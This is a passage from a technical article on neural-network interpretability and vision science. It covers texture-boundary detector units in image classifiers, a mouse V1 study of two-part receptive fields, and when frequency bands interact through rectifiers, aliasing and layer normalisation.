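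The same analysis found similar factors in other networks that lack the narrow set of intermediate units just before mixed3a, so those units are unlikely to have made the two factors look cleaner than they are. The study found counterparts of the detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network.

This is a filter-rectify-filter circuit, because mixed3a compares rectified activity from earlier layers at different places. Whether the comparison itself is non-additive depends on the detector's bias. Suppose fine texture on the left and coarse structure on the right each add 1 to the detector's input. With no bias, each half alone gives a response of 1 and both together give 2, so the responses add. With a bias of −1, each half alone gives no response and both together give 1, so the entire response is interaction. Showing each half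 next to uniform grey would distinguish these cases, which the artificial images cannot do because they always contained both halves.

The detectors mainly feed units for object boundaries in the next layer, mixed3b. Of the 20 units there with the strongest connections from the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of these respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. For example, one unit that detects vertical boundaries receives strong excitation from detectors of both polarities. These conclusions come from weights, so they show what the detectors can contribute. Ablating the 15 detectors would show how much boundary detection depends on them.

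Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found a similar arrangement in the brain. They showed mice 5,100 photographs, recorded from thousands of V1 neurons and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to create 20 images per neuron that were as different from each other as possible but were each predicted to produce at least 85 per cent of the neuron's maximum response. When they showed these images to the same mice the next day, the neurons' responses averaged 75 per cent of the maximum.

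The images revealed receptive fields with two parts. The neuron responded to any crop of a preferred texture in one part but required a fixed pattern in the other. The texture had a higher typical frequency than the fixed pattern in 77 per cent of 1,200 neurons, and a lower one in 5 per cent. Ding and colleagues then replaced the birds and backgrounds in a set of photographs with gratings. For 99 per cent of the neurons, the most effective image contained a boundary, and for 39 per cent the two sides of that boundary differed only in spatial frequency. The responses in this test are the model's predictions, not recordings.

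The recordings do not establish whether the two parts interact. Blanking the fixed part of a neuron's best image reduced the response to 74 per cent, and blanking the texture reduced it to 33 per cent. These add up to 107 per cent, so if the neurons respond weakly to a blank screen, the two parts contribute almost additively on average. Ding and colleagues describe both parts as necessary for a strong response, which is compatible with addition. They note that their description leaves out nonlinear interactions between the parts.

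### When independence is a fair approximation

These mechanisms suggest four conditions under which frequency bands should be nearly independent. The evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. All the measurements are of aliasing or harmonics, and none is a full test with two bands.

| Condition | Interaction that it reduces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | Smooth nonlinearities, normalisation, attention | Derived |
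| Early layers | Aliasing, accumulated harmonics | Aliasing measured in ResNet-34; harmonics measured only in a heart-rate network |
| Well-separated bands | Intermodulation and harmonics | Derived |
| Little subsampling | Aliasing | Measured by Zhang and by Ribeiro and Schön |

A ReLU whose input is zero on a grey image distorts a faint grating in the same proportion as a strong one. Halving the contrast halves every component of the output, so the second harmonic is always 42 per cent as strong as the fundamental. The unit behaves linearly only if its bias keeps its input away from zero. If the input is 0.5 on the grey image, two gratings that each change it by at most 0.2 cannot bring it down to zero, so their effects add exactly.

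Many transformers use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is close to $x/2+0.4x^2$ near zero. If two gratings each contribute $c$ to its input, the interaction is about $0.8c$ times the linear response, or 0.8 per cent at $c=0.01$. Interactions from layer normalisation also shrink at low contrast, but only when the gratings' variance is small compared with the background variance $s_0^2$.

Early layers meet the second condition only in part. Zhang found that, in a VGG network, the layers before the first subsampling step shifted their feature maps exactly in step with the image. This shows that they had no aliasing from subsampling, but it does not rule out harmonics, because a rectifier creates harmonics and its output still shifts with the image. Only the output of the first convolution is strictly free of interactions between bands.

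Bands that are far apart interact less if the filters before a rectifier pass one band and block the other, but harmonics of the lower band can still reach the higher one. After a grating passes through ReLU, the harmonic one octave above the fundamental has 42 per cent of the fundamental's amplitude, the harmonic two octaves above has 8 per cent, and the harmonic three octaves above has 2 per cent. Two fine gratings that are close in frequency can also affect a band far below both. For example, gratings at 56 and 70 cycles produce a component at 14 cycles, the difference between their frequencies.

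Subsampling limits the frequencies a layer can represent. A standard ResNet samples every fourth pixel after its first convolution and pooling layer, so gratings below 28 cycles per image keep their frequency up to that point. Its final 7 × 7 grid can represent only 3.5 cycles per image. Removing subsampling altogether has a drawback, because it may also remove the pooling that often accompanies it, and that pooling helps remove harmonics, as in the heart-rate network.

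A standard vision transformer applies layer normalisation from the first block, pooling over all of a token's values, whichever frequency bands they represent. Using shallow layers or widely spaced bands therefore does little to prevent interaction, and the bands could be independent mainly when contrast is low.
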